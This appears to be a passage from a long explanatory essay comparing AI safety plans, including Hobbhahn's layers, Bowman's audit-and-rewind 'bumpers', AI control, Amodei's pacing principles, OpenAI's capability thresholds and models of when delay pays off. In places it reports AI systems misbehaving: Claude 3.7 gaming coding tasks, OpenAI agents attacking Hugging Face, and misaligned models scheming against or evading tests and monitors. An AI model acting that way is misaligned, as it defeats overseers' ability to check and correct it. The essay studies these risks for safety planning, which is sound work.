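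He deliberately assumed little progress. There would be no breakthrough in alignment, only better versions of existing tools, and the AI would be the same general kind of model as before, trained with a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Governments would sign no major treaty, and the United States and Britain would pass no major AI law. He also assumed, for the sake of the plan, that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

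Under those conditions, Hobbhahn thinks developers must achieve at least two things. They must keep the model secure, so that nobody can steal it and it cannot copy itself out of the company. They must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, or hiding its real aims from them while it pursues those aims. If developers manage both, they can use that AI to do perhaps 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make its successor safe.

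The first layer of the plan contains the measures he considers indispensable. Developers should try hard to keep the chain of thought readable and faithful, so that it shows people why the model acts as it does. He would accept twice the running cost for this in ordinary use and up to five times in high-stakes use. If developers succeed, their main defense should be very detailed monitoring of both reasoning and actions, with control as the backup. If they fail, their main defense should be control that does not depend on reading the model's reasoning.

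The first layer also includes a much better understanding of how scheming arises, tests strong enough to show whether the monitoring and control are working, and tight physical and computer security. Hobbhahn doubts that a company could meet every recommendation for the highest security level within two or three years, so he settles for the level below and asks security experts to set priorities.

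The second layer is important but less urgent:

- better versions of current alignment training, to keep models open to correction
- continued research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check
- more openness about companies' safety plans, first with their own decision-makers and outside experts, and then with the public
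- a culture in which everybody puts safety first, as in few organizations outside the military

He puts fundamental research in the second layer because, with so little time, he considers it too risky to bet on solving the fundamentals first. He also doubts that a company could build the safety culture he wants before the deadline. At a minimum, he wants its leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and to look for that evidence.

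Hobbhahn deliberately leaves out the third, fourth and fifth layers that he says a great plan would contain, and compares his own plan to fitting a car with brakes but not seatbelts or airbags. He doesn't estimate how much risk each measure removes or show that the measures would fail independently. He also notices an inconsistency, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

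Hobbhahn wrote that a plan without everything in the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. One reader replied that readable reasoning and good monitoring would probably stop the first such AI from scheming successfully, even without control as a backup. Hobbhahn agreed, saying that a missing measure would leave more risk than humanity should accept but that catastrophe would be far from certain. This strengthens the case for near-term work, because a company that adopts only half the measures may still be much safer than one that adopts none.

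Two other objections are harder to answer. The plan relies on a protected American lead, but another reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's chosen security level would not stop the most capable state hackers if they made theft a top priority. A third reader observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1. If a careful developer is only nine weeks ahead, it has to make its own AI safe and also use that AI to prevent a disaster caused by somebody else's, and Hobbhahn does not explain how it would do this.

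### If governments do act

Akash Wasil, who works on AI policy, raised a broader objection in the same discussion. He called Hobbhahn's assumption that governments would not react in time plausible, but said it excluded work that could make them more likely to react, or to act sensibly if they did. A plan centered on governments would include:

- demonstrations of dangerous capabilities
- finding and preparing the right people to explain misalignment to senior officials
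- helping governments detect emergencies and respond to them
- ready-made proposals for a national or international project, and ways to verify that developers are following the rules
- a plan for what the other companies should do if one pulls far ahead

Wasil thought people should be very uncertain about what the American government would do. ChatGPT had greatly increased government attention to AI, which many people did not foresee. The September 11 attacks led quickly to the Patriot Act, which shows how fast a government can move once it treats something as a national security matter. An AI accident or a convincing demonstration might have a similar effect.

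Hobbhahn plans for government inaction without predicting it. He said he would love to see Wasil's version in more detail, and thought that writing a plan with governance as the main lever would help people set priorities in governance too. The distinction between planning for inaction and predicting it is easy to lose in practice, because governments become more likely to do nothing if everybody with useful skills plans for that case.

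Wasil's list also meets most of the triage criteria. Writing a verification proposal or briefing officials takes months and works with current models. Another reader suggested using the AI systems themselves to speed up technical work on governance, while companies and governments enforced a rule against building anything vastly superhuman. The case for near-term work can therefore include governance as well as technical work, although most published plans are mainly technical.

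### Clymer's imagined developer

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), Josh Clymer considers what a responsible AI developer should do, using an imagined company called Magma. He leaves more room for stopping than Hobbhahn does. Magma could aim to automate safety research well enough that its human researchers can hand over the work, to help bring about a long, coordinated pause, or to give up its place at the frontier and let others overtake it.

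Clymer's priorities for Magma depend on how capable its AI is. Until AI substantially speeds up its software research, Magma should keep developing quickly to stay near the front, and spend most of its safety resources on raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI, and preparing very strong security.

Clymer thinks uncertainty about how hard safety is makes "shut it all down now" less attractive to Magma. In the two-year model, a leader who was sure of Person B's view would conclude that no feasible amount of near-term research could align the next systems. But a leader unsure whether A or B is right has a reason to keep the option of automating the research open, while building support for a pause in case B is right. That leader can expect better evidence about the difficulty once AI is more capable. If Magma shut down alone, it would lose much of its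 influence over other developers, who would carry on.

The same uncertainty can support stopping sooner. If safety may be very hard and a mistake would be permanent, Magma's leaders might want to find out how hard it is before going much further. Fast development by Magma also puts pressure on its rivals, which may shorten everybody's deadline. Clymer's reasoning is most convincing when a shutdown would be unilateral, since other developers would build the same systems a little later, but it is much weaker against a shutdown that includes those developers.

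### Catching misalignment and trying again

In *Putting up Bumpers*, Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, offers a plan for aligning early human-level AI systems without first understanding alignment deeply. The plan is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The developer may make mistakes in aligning a system, but enough checks along the way should catch them before they do serious harm.

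The process runs as follows:

1. The developer trains a model with existing methods to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. At several points during this training, staff audit the model for misalignment in many ways at once. They examine its internal workings and try to provoke bad behavior.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause. They might read the training records, test earlier versions of the model or run small experiments.
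4. They rewind the training as far as necessary and change whatever seems to have caused the problem.
5. They train and audit the model again, and repeat the process until the warning signs stop. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.
6. They then start using the model more widely but continue to monitor it. A serious warning sign sends them back to looking for a cause.

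Anthropic had already gone through a small version of this loop. Tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed the model gaming its coding tasks instead of solving them. The company adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Bowman would prefer a thorough understanding of alignment, but expects this could easily take many years. Given weak regulation, strong competition and the benefits of powerful AI, he thinks developers can't count on having that long. His plan is a bet that existing methods can align early human-level systems, though not reliably, and that some known test would reveal a dangerously misaligned one before it caused irrecoverable harm. He doesn't expect any single test to be reliable enough, but thinks half a dozen good ones together could be.

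The benefit of running several tests depends on how independent their failures are. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six tests misses half of all misaligned models. If their failures are independent, a misaligned model passes all six with probability (1/2)<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. If the tests all miss the same half, the probability is 50%, the same as with one test.

The number of retries matters as well. Let *p* be the chance that a given round of training produces an aligned model, and *e* the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If aligned models always pass, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

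(1 − *p*)*e* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

With independent tests and *p* = 0.5, the developer needs about two attempts, and the model that passes has a 1.5% chance of being misaligned. With *p* = 0.05, it needs about 15 attempts and the chance rises to 23%, even though the tests are equally good. A pass is therefore less reassuring after many failures, because the failures suggest that *p* is low.

Bowman worries that each time the developer changes the training in response to a test, it may select for models that fool that test, which would also raise *e*. The formula leaves this out. He thinks excellent and varied tests might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three tests could fail after a handful. Some misaligned models might also try to evade the tests. He recommends having a separate team build misaligned models designed to evade them, and adding new tests late in the process.

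Bowman intends the approach for systems about as capable as human experts. He expects both his main assumptions to weaken once AI becomes far better than people at reasoning, since current training methods may no longer work and the AI may get around the tests in ways no human would think of. He hopes that earlier, aligned systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

### How control stands in for missing time

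Most of these plans depend on a period in which AI is capable enough to do useful safety research but not yet capable enough to escape human safeguards. During that period a developer could get years' worth of research done in months. But the developer may not know whether the AI is aligned. Waiting for proof would mean missing the period, while trusting the AI without proof could let a misaligned AI sabotage the research meant to make its successors safe.

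Control is meant to offer a third option. The developer treats the AI like an insider it cannot trust, as Shah and colleagues recommend, so the AI can do useful research before anyone has shown that it is aligned. Hobbhahn imagines thousands of copies of a system about as capable as a human researcher, working in parallel while the developer monitors each one.

Bowman's bumpers plan needs some of the same safeguards as control but uses them differently. Developers using control prepare for an AI that may be as misaligned as possible. Under Bowman's plan, developers collect evidence about how well aligned the model is and can use it to decide which safeguards to build. The two approaches can support each other, since the bumpers might miss a misaligned model that control still prevents from doing harm.

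*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on control at Redwood Research, as saying that a developer might "quite optimistically" get one year of AI that triples the pace of safety work and another year of AI that multiplies it by ten. Those two years would add (3 − 1) × 1 + (10 − 1) × 1 = 11 extra years of research. Greenblatt expects delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular to cut this by about half, leaving around six extra years.

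Six more years would be enough to remove all of Person A's risk. But the estimate assumes that the developer has two years with these systems and uses them for safety. The same AI can also speed up the research that makes AI more capable. If it does, the tenfold year could shrink to a few months. The developer would then have to slow down deliberately to get the safety benefit, even though that benefit was supposed to make slowing down unnecessary.

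Hobbhahn wants developers to use each new system for safety work first, so that it can help protect its successor, and he argues that they need to prepare for this well in advance. Telling an AI to "solve alignment" would be a bad plan, because the instruction is vague, the developer may have no good reason to trust the AI, and people may not be able to tell whether its solution is any good. To prepare, he suggests writing well-defined research projects, along with measures of success that an AI would find hard to game.

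In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith makes a related proposal for the problem of checking results. He is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof. AI could do a huge amount of this work first, and the results could help people safely automate the rest. This makes the period more productive, but it leaves the research that is hardest to check until last, when the least time remains. If alignment depends mainly on the kind of conceptual work that Soares describes, control may add many years of research of the wrong kind.

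### How the plans have changed since 2025

The plans now put more weight on using AI for safety work immediately. In January 2025, Hobbhahn was mainly concerned with safely reaching the point where AI could work as a researcher. That April, he argued in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that developers should already be automating whatever safety work they could. He thought the models available then were ready for many procedures that people had designed, such as generating tests or searching for a model's weaknesses, but he was much more skeptical about research in which AI also supplies the ideas.

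METR's findings from late 2026 fit that distinction fairly well: AI already seems to drive most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but the models could not design useful evaluations. Hobbhahn had hoped that specialized systems could build and maintain millions of good evaluations at least one generation before AI could automate AI research as a whole. That may still happen where people specify what to test and AI builds the tests, but deciding what is worth testing seems harder to hand over.

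Much of the time the plans allowed for has also passed. Hobbhahn expected AI to do eight-hour machine learning tasks reliably in 2026. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours, so he was somewhat early, but his date of 2027 is now close to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Under Hobbhahn's timeline, a two-year safety project made sense when he published it, but one started in December 2026 would finish too late.

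Bowman wrote in 2025 that widespread use of AI had not revealed any deep divergence from what developers intended. That claim is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. But people noticed and investigated the attack, and Bowman's method depends on warnings of that kind.

Hobbhahn planned for a world in which nobody would stop racing. That assumption has become less secure, since by late 2026 Amodei was publicly arguing for pacing AI development, though not for a pause. More recent plans often allow for different amounts of cooperation. Greenblatt's, for instance, vary with a developer's lead time. Bowman's proposal always needed some of this flexibility. He warned that aligning a human-level system might be enormously slow and expensive, in which case his method would succeed only if competition and regulation gave developers enough time.

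## The case for slowing down and working on safety at the same time

Bowman's method may need more time than competition leaves. Because of problems like this one, a third group concludes that safety research and restraint depend on each other. Research protects nobody if it comes too late, and a halt won't make the next system any less dangerous unless people learn something during it.

In the two-year model, research at *s* times today's pace for *T* years produces *s* × *T* years' worth of results. Six extra months alone would give Person A 2.5 years' worth, and 20% faster research alone would give 2.4. Either amount is short of the three-year case, so the risk stays at 70%. With both, A gets 1.2 × 2.5 = 3 years' worth and the risk falls to 30%. The drop is this sudden only because A's estimate uses a few round numbers. With a smoother estimate, each measure would help a little alone,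 but every added month would still produce 20% more research at the faster pace.

### Carlsmith's three factors

Carlsmith has worked out the combined view in a series of essays on the alignment problem. In one of them, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he distinguishes three things a civilization must be able to do:

- Safety progress: develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation: track and forecast how much risk a given step in AI development involves.
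- Capability restraint: steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

Carlsmith describes a range of capability within which people can develop AI safely. Safety progress widens that range through better control over an AI's motives, limits on what a misbehaving AI could do, and stronger defenses in the outside world. Developers need restraint to stay inside the range and risk evaluation to know where it ends.

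A failure in one factor can waste the other two. A company that is willing to stop but cannot judge the danger may stop at the wrong point. If it stops at the right point and then makes no safety progress, it can never safely start again. Some near-term work already covers two factors. Bowman's audits, for example, help a developer fix a model and also give the developer a reason to stop if the warning signs persist.

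Carlsmith writes that people who reject restraint altogether, while admitting that humanity may need it to survive, are in effect planning to die in the scenarios where humanity does need it.

### Stopping and approving the next step

Carlsmith calls stopping development "red-lighting" and approving its next step "green-lighting". A proposal to shut everything down indefinitely covers only red-lighting. He thinks a system of restraint should also let safety research continue, approve further development once it is safe enough, and preferably let people use harmless kinds of AI in the meantime. Letting research continue takes planning, because automated alignment research needs capable models and a lot of computing power. A ban that removed both would also remove the fastest way to make progress on safety during the pause.

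He prefers something like a responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to having certain safeguards in place before it moves to each new level of capability. Nobody assumes that passing the checks at one level solves the problem for good. He warns against imagining one long pause in which researchers make a lot of progress and the race then resumes as before.

The standard for passing could also change if unapproved projects were catching up. Regulators might then approve a step they would otherwise have refused, because refusing could leave the lead to somebody more reckless. Carlsmith also opposes requiring a formal proof or near-universal agreement before development may resume, since the world faces other dangers while it waits. This flexibility is reasonable but easy to abuse. A company that wants to hurry can nearly always point to a competitor, so it matters a great deal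 who decides whether a project passes.

Within one country, a regulator could make the decision. A company would submit a safety case, and officials would approve or refuse the next step without developing AI themselves, just as aviation authorities certify aircraft without building them. The companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government could make this work.

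Carlsmith is much less optimistic about doing the same between rival countries. To judge an American safety case, an international body might have to see how the model works. If some of the body's staff came from China, or secretly worked for China, the United States would expect American methods to leak. Leaked methods could speed up any secret project, which would shorten the time the agreement could safely last. The leading country would also give up much of its technical advantage. Carlsmith mentions possible ways around this, such as sharing the secrets openly or having AI systems check the evidence without revealing it, but he doesn't present any as ready to use.

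Repeated checks look most workable inside a single country. Rival countries may find it easier to agree on a plain stop, because they wouldn't have to show each other safety cases, but a plain stop includes no way of restarting development.

### Why Carlsmith would not rely on a ban alone

Some advocates of a ban think people worried about AI should stop trying to align AI systems and put nearly all their effort into the ban. Carlsmith reads Yudkowsky and Soares as close to this view, because they have said humanity should not attempt technical alignment until it has smarter researchers. He notes that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability research.

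Carlsmith rejects focusing only on bans because he sees many realistic futures in which technical work improves humanity's chances, some with a lot of restraint and some with little. If a ban never happens, or lasts three years and collapses, people will have to rely on whatever safety methods they have by then. Technical work can also strengthen the argument for restraint, for example by showing that a model is dangerous.

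He grants that the sole focus would make more sense for somebody highly confident that humanity will survive only with an international ban lasting several decades. He doesn't think anybody should be that confident.

The confidence would have to be very high. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Person B is right and gives A's view the other 10%. Doubling the pace of research lowers A's risk by 40 percentage points, so it lowers this person's overall risk by 4 points. A halt long enough for B would remove all 70 points. A campaign for such a halt would therefore have to raise its chance of happening by about 6 percentage points to do as much good as the doubling. That might be possible, but it would be hard for a campaign seeking a worldwide ban lasting more than 30 years.

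Carlsmith's support for restraint has limits too. He worries most about plans that merge AI development into one project, or that depend on one country becoming strong enough to impose the rules on others, because either would concentrate a lot of power. He also worries that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. He thinks these dangers could make a particular halt a mistake even if a significant risk from misaligned AI remained.

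### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's head, Amodei, took a similar position in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

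On November 30, Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considers a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely." He proposes five principles for legislation, most of which Lifland quotes at length:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they sell it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
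2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators. Independent evaluators with roughly the access of employees would check whether a company's safeguards are adequate and work as the company describes.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend this period.
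5. Pacing the frontier. Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

In Carlsmith's terms, the first three principles mostly improve risk evaluation and the other two provide restraint. The fourth shows most clearly how a slowdown and safety work can go together. People get time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and the model can work on safety in the meantime. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version in which it will still use new models for safety and security research, once it has confirmed that they are safe to use internally. It has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to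 safety and related work, and is moving over a hundred more.

Amodei's plan depends on his belief that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Zvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Zvi accepts that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. That does not show that good practice and moderate caution would be enough for superintelligence, and most people who want a halt think they would not be. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Zvi finds no explanation of how the company would realize this.

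If Person B is right, careful practice will not solve the problem in time, but the fifth principle might still prevent a catastrophe. If officials demanded strong evidence of safety and no company could supply it, the threshold would become an indefinite halt, regardless of Amodei's view of halts. If they accepted weak evidence, companies following his plan would still build something nobody can control. Much of the disagreement about his premise is therefore also about how strict the standard would be.

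Zvi doubts that the standards would constrain companies. A company could write risk reports that satisfy the rules but ignore their spirit, and he says AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also criticizes Anthropic's wider strategy, a "race to the top" in which a leading company pushes its competitors toward better safety practices. Amodei admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the field. Zvi thinks the improvement in everyone's practices is not worth the added speed, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate.

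Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project object mainly that a domestic slowdown would be too short, since they think safety needs many more years than the American lead provides. They support the first three principles and like the waiting period, though they would make it longer. They have less faith in thresholds tied to safety evidence, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. One advantage of a cap is that nobody has to decide whether a particular model is safe. Lifland thinks disputes over blocking models are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

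Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

Amodei's first reason against stopping is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong argument against stopping alone but a weaker one against stopping together, as an example from Carlsmith shows. Suppose a country's leaders expect a 50% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, a 60% chance if their rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, they have reason to race too, because winning lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and gives them more influence over the world that follows. If the rival is holding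 back, they would do better to hold back too, because racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate. Each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Leaders who assume that their rival will race can therefore cause the race they feared. Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation must be a stag hunt, and leaders who don't believe in the danger might race anyway. But to rule out a joint halt, Amodei would need to show that China would keep racing even if the United States stopped, or that a joint halt would be a mistake for some other reason. Zvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everybody who mattered.

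### OpenAI's proposed thresholds

OpenAI's leaders published proposals of their own in the same weeks. On November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on common limits to how capable their models may become. His main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next at position *i*, its loss over *n* positions is

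*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p<sub>i</sub>*

and its perplexity, with natural logarithms, is *e<sup>L</sup>*. A model that predicts better gives higher probabilities to what comes next, so both numbers fall.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a set of its internal code. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began to get solutions to open mathematical problems with a model at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for that model, which means the later model was about as uncertain at each step as someone choosing among 2.1 equally likely options. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

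Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example is a successor to today's methods of monitoring the chain of thought. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect.

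Pachocki's limit links restraint to safety work more closely than Amodei's waiting period does. The waiting period can end before anyone has learned much, unless an agency extends it. Pachocki's limit would stay in place until researchers reached the milestone, so a company that wanted to build more capable models would have a strong reason to fund research on monitoring.

Pachocki lists several weaknesses in the measure. Companies use different data, perplexity doesn't translate directly into success at particular tasks, and a model can become more capable by reasoning at length without any change in its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss measures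 a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model learns skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements, but the limit would then depend on how good those measurements are.

The effect of a limit also depends on what is speeding up each company's progress. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in its research. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If both accounts are right, a rule against using new models in AI research would currently slow Anthropic more than OpenAI, whereas a limit on capability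 would apply to a model however it was made.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They agree with Amodei that companies should keep building more capable AI, and with Pachocki that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they also want the test for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether its competitors held themselves to similar standards, and Altman and Brockman say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They propose shared rules so that the most careful company is no longer penalized.

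Altman and Brockman also want a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which neither Amodei's principles nor Pachocki's thresholds include. The limit would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, because something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". It could rise as confidence in safety methods grew and as people became more capable. Person A thinks more years of alignment research would remove most of the danger, but Altman and Brockman's argument implies that some would remain even after alignment succeeded, and that people would have to reduce it by deciding not to build certain systems. In Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

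None of these proposals binds anybody yet. They are still notable concessions, because each comes from people who profit from going faster.

### Whether to halt early or late

If developers can stop for only a limited time, they have to decide when. Stopping early keeps them away from dangerous systems while the halt lasts, but stopping later would give them more capable AI to help with the safety research.

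An alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* gives a detailed argument for waiting. Its authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describe it as a rough draft. They imagine a fairly responsible company that is between 1 and 12 months ahead of its nearest competitor and willing to slow down for several months, in a world without an international agreement. The company would proceed as follows:

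1. It prepares until AI makes the labor in AI research about three times as productive.
2. It goes on developing more capable models. Meanwhile it strengthens its safeguards against scheming and gets as much safety research from the AI as it can.
3. It pauses when its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and technical safety research, provided that somebody can make it trustworthy.
4. It spends most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and good at safety research.
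5. It hands the management of further development to the AI. It keeps part of its lead for this stage, because the AI will also need time to make its own successors safe.

Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control in the second stage because they think saving the company's time for the fourth will lower total risk. Their argument depends on control methods keeping the danger before the pause fairly low compared with the danger after it.

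A halt can be much more useful if it comes later. Suppose that Person A's two years of research are fixed and the leading company can add a six-month halt. If the company halts now, A gets 2.5 years' worth of research and the risk stays at 70%. If it waits until AI has made safety research ten times as fast, the six months produce five years' worth, which brings A's total to seven and the risk to 10%, plus whatever risk the company ran in getting that far. At today's pace, a halt would have to last five years to produce as much research as those six months.

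A six-month halt now wouldn't remove the risk of reaching a dangerous level, because the company would resume work toward it when the halt ended. An early halt avoids that danger only if it lasts or if researchers use it to make the later steps safer.

The late halt loses most of this advantage if AI doesn't help much with the research that matters. Greenblatt called a tenfold multiplier quite optimistic. If AI made the hardest conceptual research only 1.5 times as fast, six months would produce nine months' worth of research. A would have 2.75 years' worth in total, and the risk would still be 70%.

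Greenblatt and Larsen would make several exceptions. A company should consider slowing down earlier in these cases:

- Its control methods will stop working before its AI reaches the planned level.
- It has such a large lead that it can pause early and still have enough time left for the later pause.
- Its security is poor, and China's progress comes mostly from stolen American models and methods. Slowing down then costs little, because it slows China as well.

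And in some cases a company should go beyond the planned level before it stops:

- It can control more capable AI and get useful work from it, and the research is waiting on better AI rather than on people who need time to understand the results.
- It has a reliable way to prevent scheming at higher levels but hasn't finished the other work it needs to do before handing over.
- It doesn't intend to hand over to AI and needs more capable systems for something else, such as emulating human brains.
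- The company's leaders refuse to stop, and its safety staff can do nothing about it. The staff may then need the help of more capable AI to get even basic safety work done.

The first exception on the early list may apply often. A company can't be sure in advance that its control methods will hold, and it may not discover a flaw until an AI gets around them. A late halt therefore depends heavily on risk evaluation. The company has to recognize the right level to stop at, and if it notices too late, it will have taken the extra risk without getting the benefit.

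A company also has to be willing to stop when its AI has become extremely valuable. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies will, and expect them to pass the important thresholds without a deliberate decision, until the people in charge are too slow to follow what the AI is doing. Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly because it lets the company practice stopping, and a company that has already stopped several times for two weeks may find it easier to stop for six months.

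The roadmap is advice for a company with very little time to spend, and Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows it. This advice is compatible with the AI Futures Project's call for an immediate pause, because the group wants that pause to lead to an agreement that would last for years. Countries that can stop together for that long have less reason to take dangerous steps before stopping than a single company with six months to spend.

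Carlsmith adds a reason for stopping earlier that is unrelated to alignment. As AI becomes more capable, more people may become able to cause a biological catastrophe, and defenses may not improve fast enough. Each year of a halt would then be more dangerous if the halt began later. As an illustration, if the yearly risk were 0.1% at today's level of AI and 1% at a later level, a four-year halt would carry a total risk of about 0.4% if it began now and about 4% if it began at the later level.

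The danger during a halt depends on who can use the existing models. If companies had already released models with dangerous capabilities, especially models that anybody can download, the public would be exposed for as long as the halt lasted. A company that paused before releasing its most capable model would add much less to the danger.

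## How much each added year would lower the risk

Anyone asked to give up profits, a lead over a rival or earlier cures for disease to gain more time needs some idea of how much safer each extra year would make the world. Nobody has measured this. The published figures are personal estimates or results from models whose builders had to assume much of the answer.

### Greenblatt's five plans

One of the few sets of estimates that runs from plenty of time to almost none comes from the control researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He describes five plans, ordered by how much political will they need. (They are not the AI Futures Project's plans, although some of the letters are the same.)

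- Plan A: Countries cooperate closely and gain about ten years. They invest heavily in safety and let AI become more capable slowly and under control.
- Plan B: The American government secures one to three years of lead and spends it on a concentrated safety effort.
- Plan C: The leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands further work over to AI, possibly with rough methods.
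- Plan D: The company as a whole hardly cares. A small team inside it, with limited computing power, gets what safety research it can from the AI and prepares for a handover that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E: Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to create more political will.

Greenblatt's personal estimates of the risk of an AI takeover are 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Kokotajlo's own Plan A also relies on an international agreement, and he expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe under it. The two researchers are estimating slightly different events, but their figures suggest that even people who have worked on the same scenario can differ by a factor of two on how much risk would remain with an added decade.

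Dividing the 68 points between Plans A and E by ten years overstates how much each year lowers the risk, at about seven points, because the people in Plan A also try much harder. They have government backing, far more money and computing power for safety, and permission to slow down when something looks wrong. Ten extra years would achieve much less if the people in Plan E used them as carelessly as they use the time they have. Similarly, a company that moved from Plan D to Plan C would gain both some months and leaders who wanted to use them.

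### When another year is worth the wait

One can calculate how fast the risk would have to fall to justify waiting, even without knowing how fast it does fall. Let *P* be the probability that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe if built now, and let *m* be the background risk, meaning the yearly chance of dying from another cause that a safe superintelligence would have prevented.

If people build it now, things go well with probability 1 − *P*. If they wait a year, *P* falls by some amount *d*, but a share *m* of those who would have benefited die first. The chance of living to see a good outcome is then (1 − *m*)(1 − *P* + *d*). For small values of *m*, this is larger than 1 − *P* when

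*d* > *m*(1 − *P*).

Carlsmith's background rates, mentioned earlier, were 0.75% a year for the death of an individual and 0.1% for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. With these rates, a year of delay has to remove at least this much risk:

| Risk if built now | Background risk of 0.75% | Background risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.225 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.675 points | 0.09 points |

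The required fall in risk is smaller when *P* is high, because people who die during the delay then lose a smaller chance of a good outcome. They lose a 30% chance if *P* is 70%, and a 90% chance if *P* is 10%. Carlsmith says a delay must remove 0.1 to 1 percentage point of risk a year. His test is a little stricter than this one because he rounds up and doesn't adjust for *P*.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder reached an equivalent condition for humanity as a whole, which should wait as long as the chance of success grows by a larger proportion each year than the background rate of extinction. Binder also noted that actors who think mainly of their own survival face a higher background risk, so they stop waiting sooner. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore make a catastrophe more likely if the technique lowers the risk enough for these actors to build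 superintelligence, but not enough to make building it worthwhile for humanity.

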